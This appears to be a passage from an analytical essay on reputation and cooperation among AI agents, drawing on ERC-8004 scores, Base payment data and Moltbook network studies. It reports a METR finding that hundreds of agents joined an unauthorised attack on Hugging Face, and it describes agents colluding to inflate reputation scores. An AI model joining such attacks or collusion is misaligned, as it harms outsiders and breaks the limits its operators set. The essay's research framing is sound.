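The designers of ERC-8004 expect clients to consult an agent's record before hiring it, but it is unclear whether clients do. Most work takes place outside the blockchain, and Xiong and colleagues did not study how scores affect hiring or whether manipulated scores cause losses. Some companies calculate their own scores. Helixa, for example, ignores the registry's average and publishes a score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base, but publishing scores doesn't show that they predict good conduct.

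Payment records are somewhat more informative because they show that someone paid an agent. Among agents on Base with identifiable payments, the median agent had received $0.70 and the average agent $16.74. These small sums suggest that few agents had much business to lose by cheating. However, the records don't show whether an agent delivered what it had promised, or whether the client had compared that agent with others.

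### The network on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site where AI agents write posts, comments and replies. Its public records include each agent's followers, number of posts and karma score. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) represents these discussions as a network, with a link from each agent to each author it replies to.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a small-world network with short paths and a clustering coefficient of 0.47, averaged over agents. Pooling all pairs of neighbours instead gave only 0.04, because a hub with 1,000 neighbours contributes nearly 500,000 pairs, while an agent with two neighbours contributes one. Many agents thus have neighbours who talk to one another, but the neighbours of hubs rarely do.

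Agents replied to an average of 11.7 others, but the median agent replied to only one. Just under 20% of links ran in both directions, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. Agents with many links tended to interact with agents that had few. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) describes this pattern as unusual for human networks with high clustering.

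This resembles the leaders and followers in Du and Fu's simulations, but agents there became hubs by cooperating, while an agent on Moltbook may become one just by posting often or early. A reply can be helpful, hostile or empty, so a link doesn't show that one agent gave something up to help another. The low share of two-way links doesn't measure defection either.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) examines how karma, followers and activity are correlated. Such correlations can't establish that agents use karma to choose whom to answer, because an agent that receives many replies may also have more chances to earn karma. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another early study of MoltBook, cites a Reuters report that the security firm Wiz had found a big security hole in the site, so we shouldn't assume that every post came from the agent named as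 its author.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Cooperation among agents can harm outsiders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

The donation game leaves out harm to outsiders, since only the two players gain or lose. On ERC-8004, accounts that work together to raise an agent's score may be cooperating by the game's definition, but they mislead everyone who relies on the score. Partner choice could strengthen such a group, because its members would have excellent records with one another and would prefer each other as partners. A reputation record can reveal the harm only if outsiders can add to it and agents take their reports into account.

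### What a field study would have to record

No published field study appears to have measured how often deployed agents cooperate, or whether choosing partners by reputation makes them cooperate more. To do so, researchers would need a log of:

- what each agent promised and delivered, what this cost it and what it was worth to its partner
- which candidates an agent considered and which records it saw before choosing
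- which offers it refused and which partnerships it ended
- who owned each agent and which model it ran on

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* already links identities, declared services and ratings, but it doesn't record deliveries or the choices agents made between candidates.

Researchers could also measure how much other agents value a good record by repeating the eBay experiment with the same agent's services offered under an established and a new identity. With about 5,000 pairs of offers instead of 198, the confidence interval would be roughly five times narrower. To find out whether records make agents more reliable, a marketplace could show sellers' records to buyers in randomly chosen groups of traders, hide them in the other groups, and compare how often sellers deliver.

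A study of how defection spreads would also have to distinguish influence from partner choice. If two linked agents both cheat, one may have influenced the other, or they may have become partners because honest agents avoided them both. A platform could tell these apart by assigning some partners at random, including partners from distant parts of the network, and checking whether agents assigned a cheating partner later cheat others more often.
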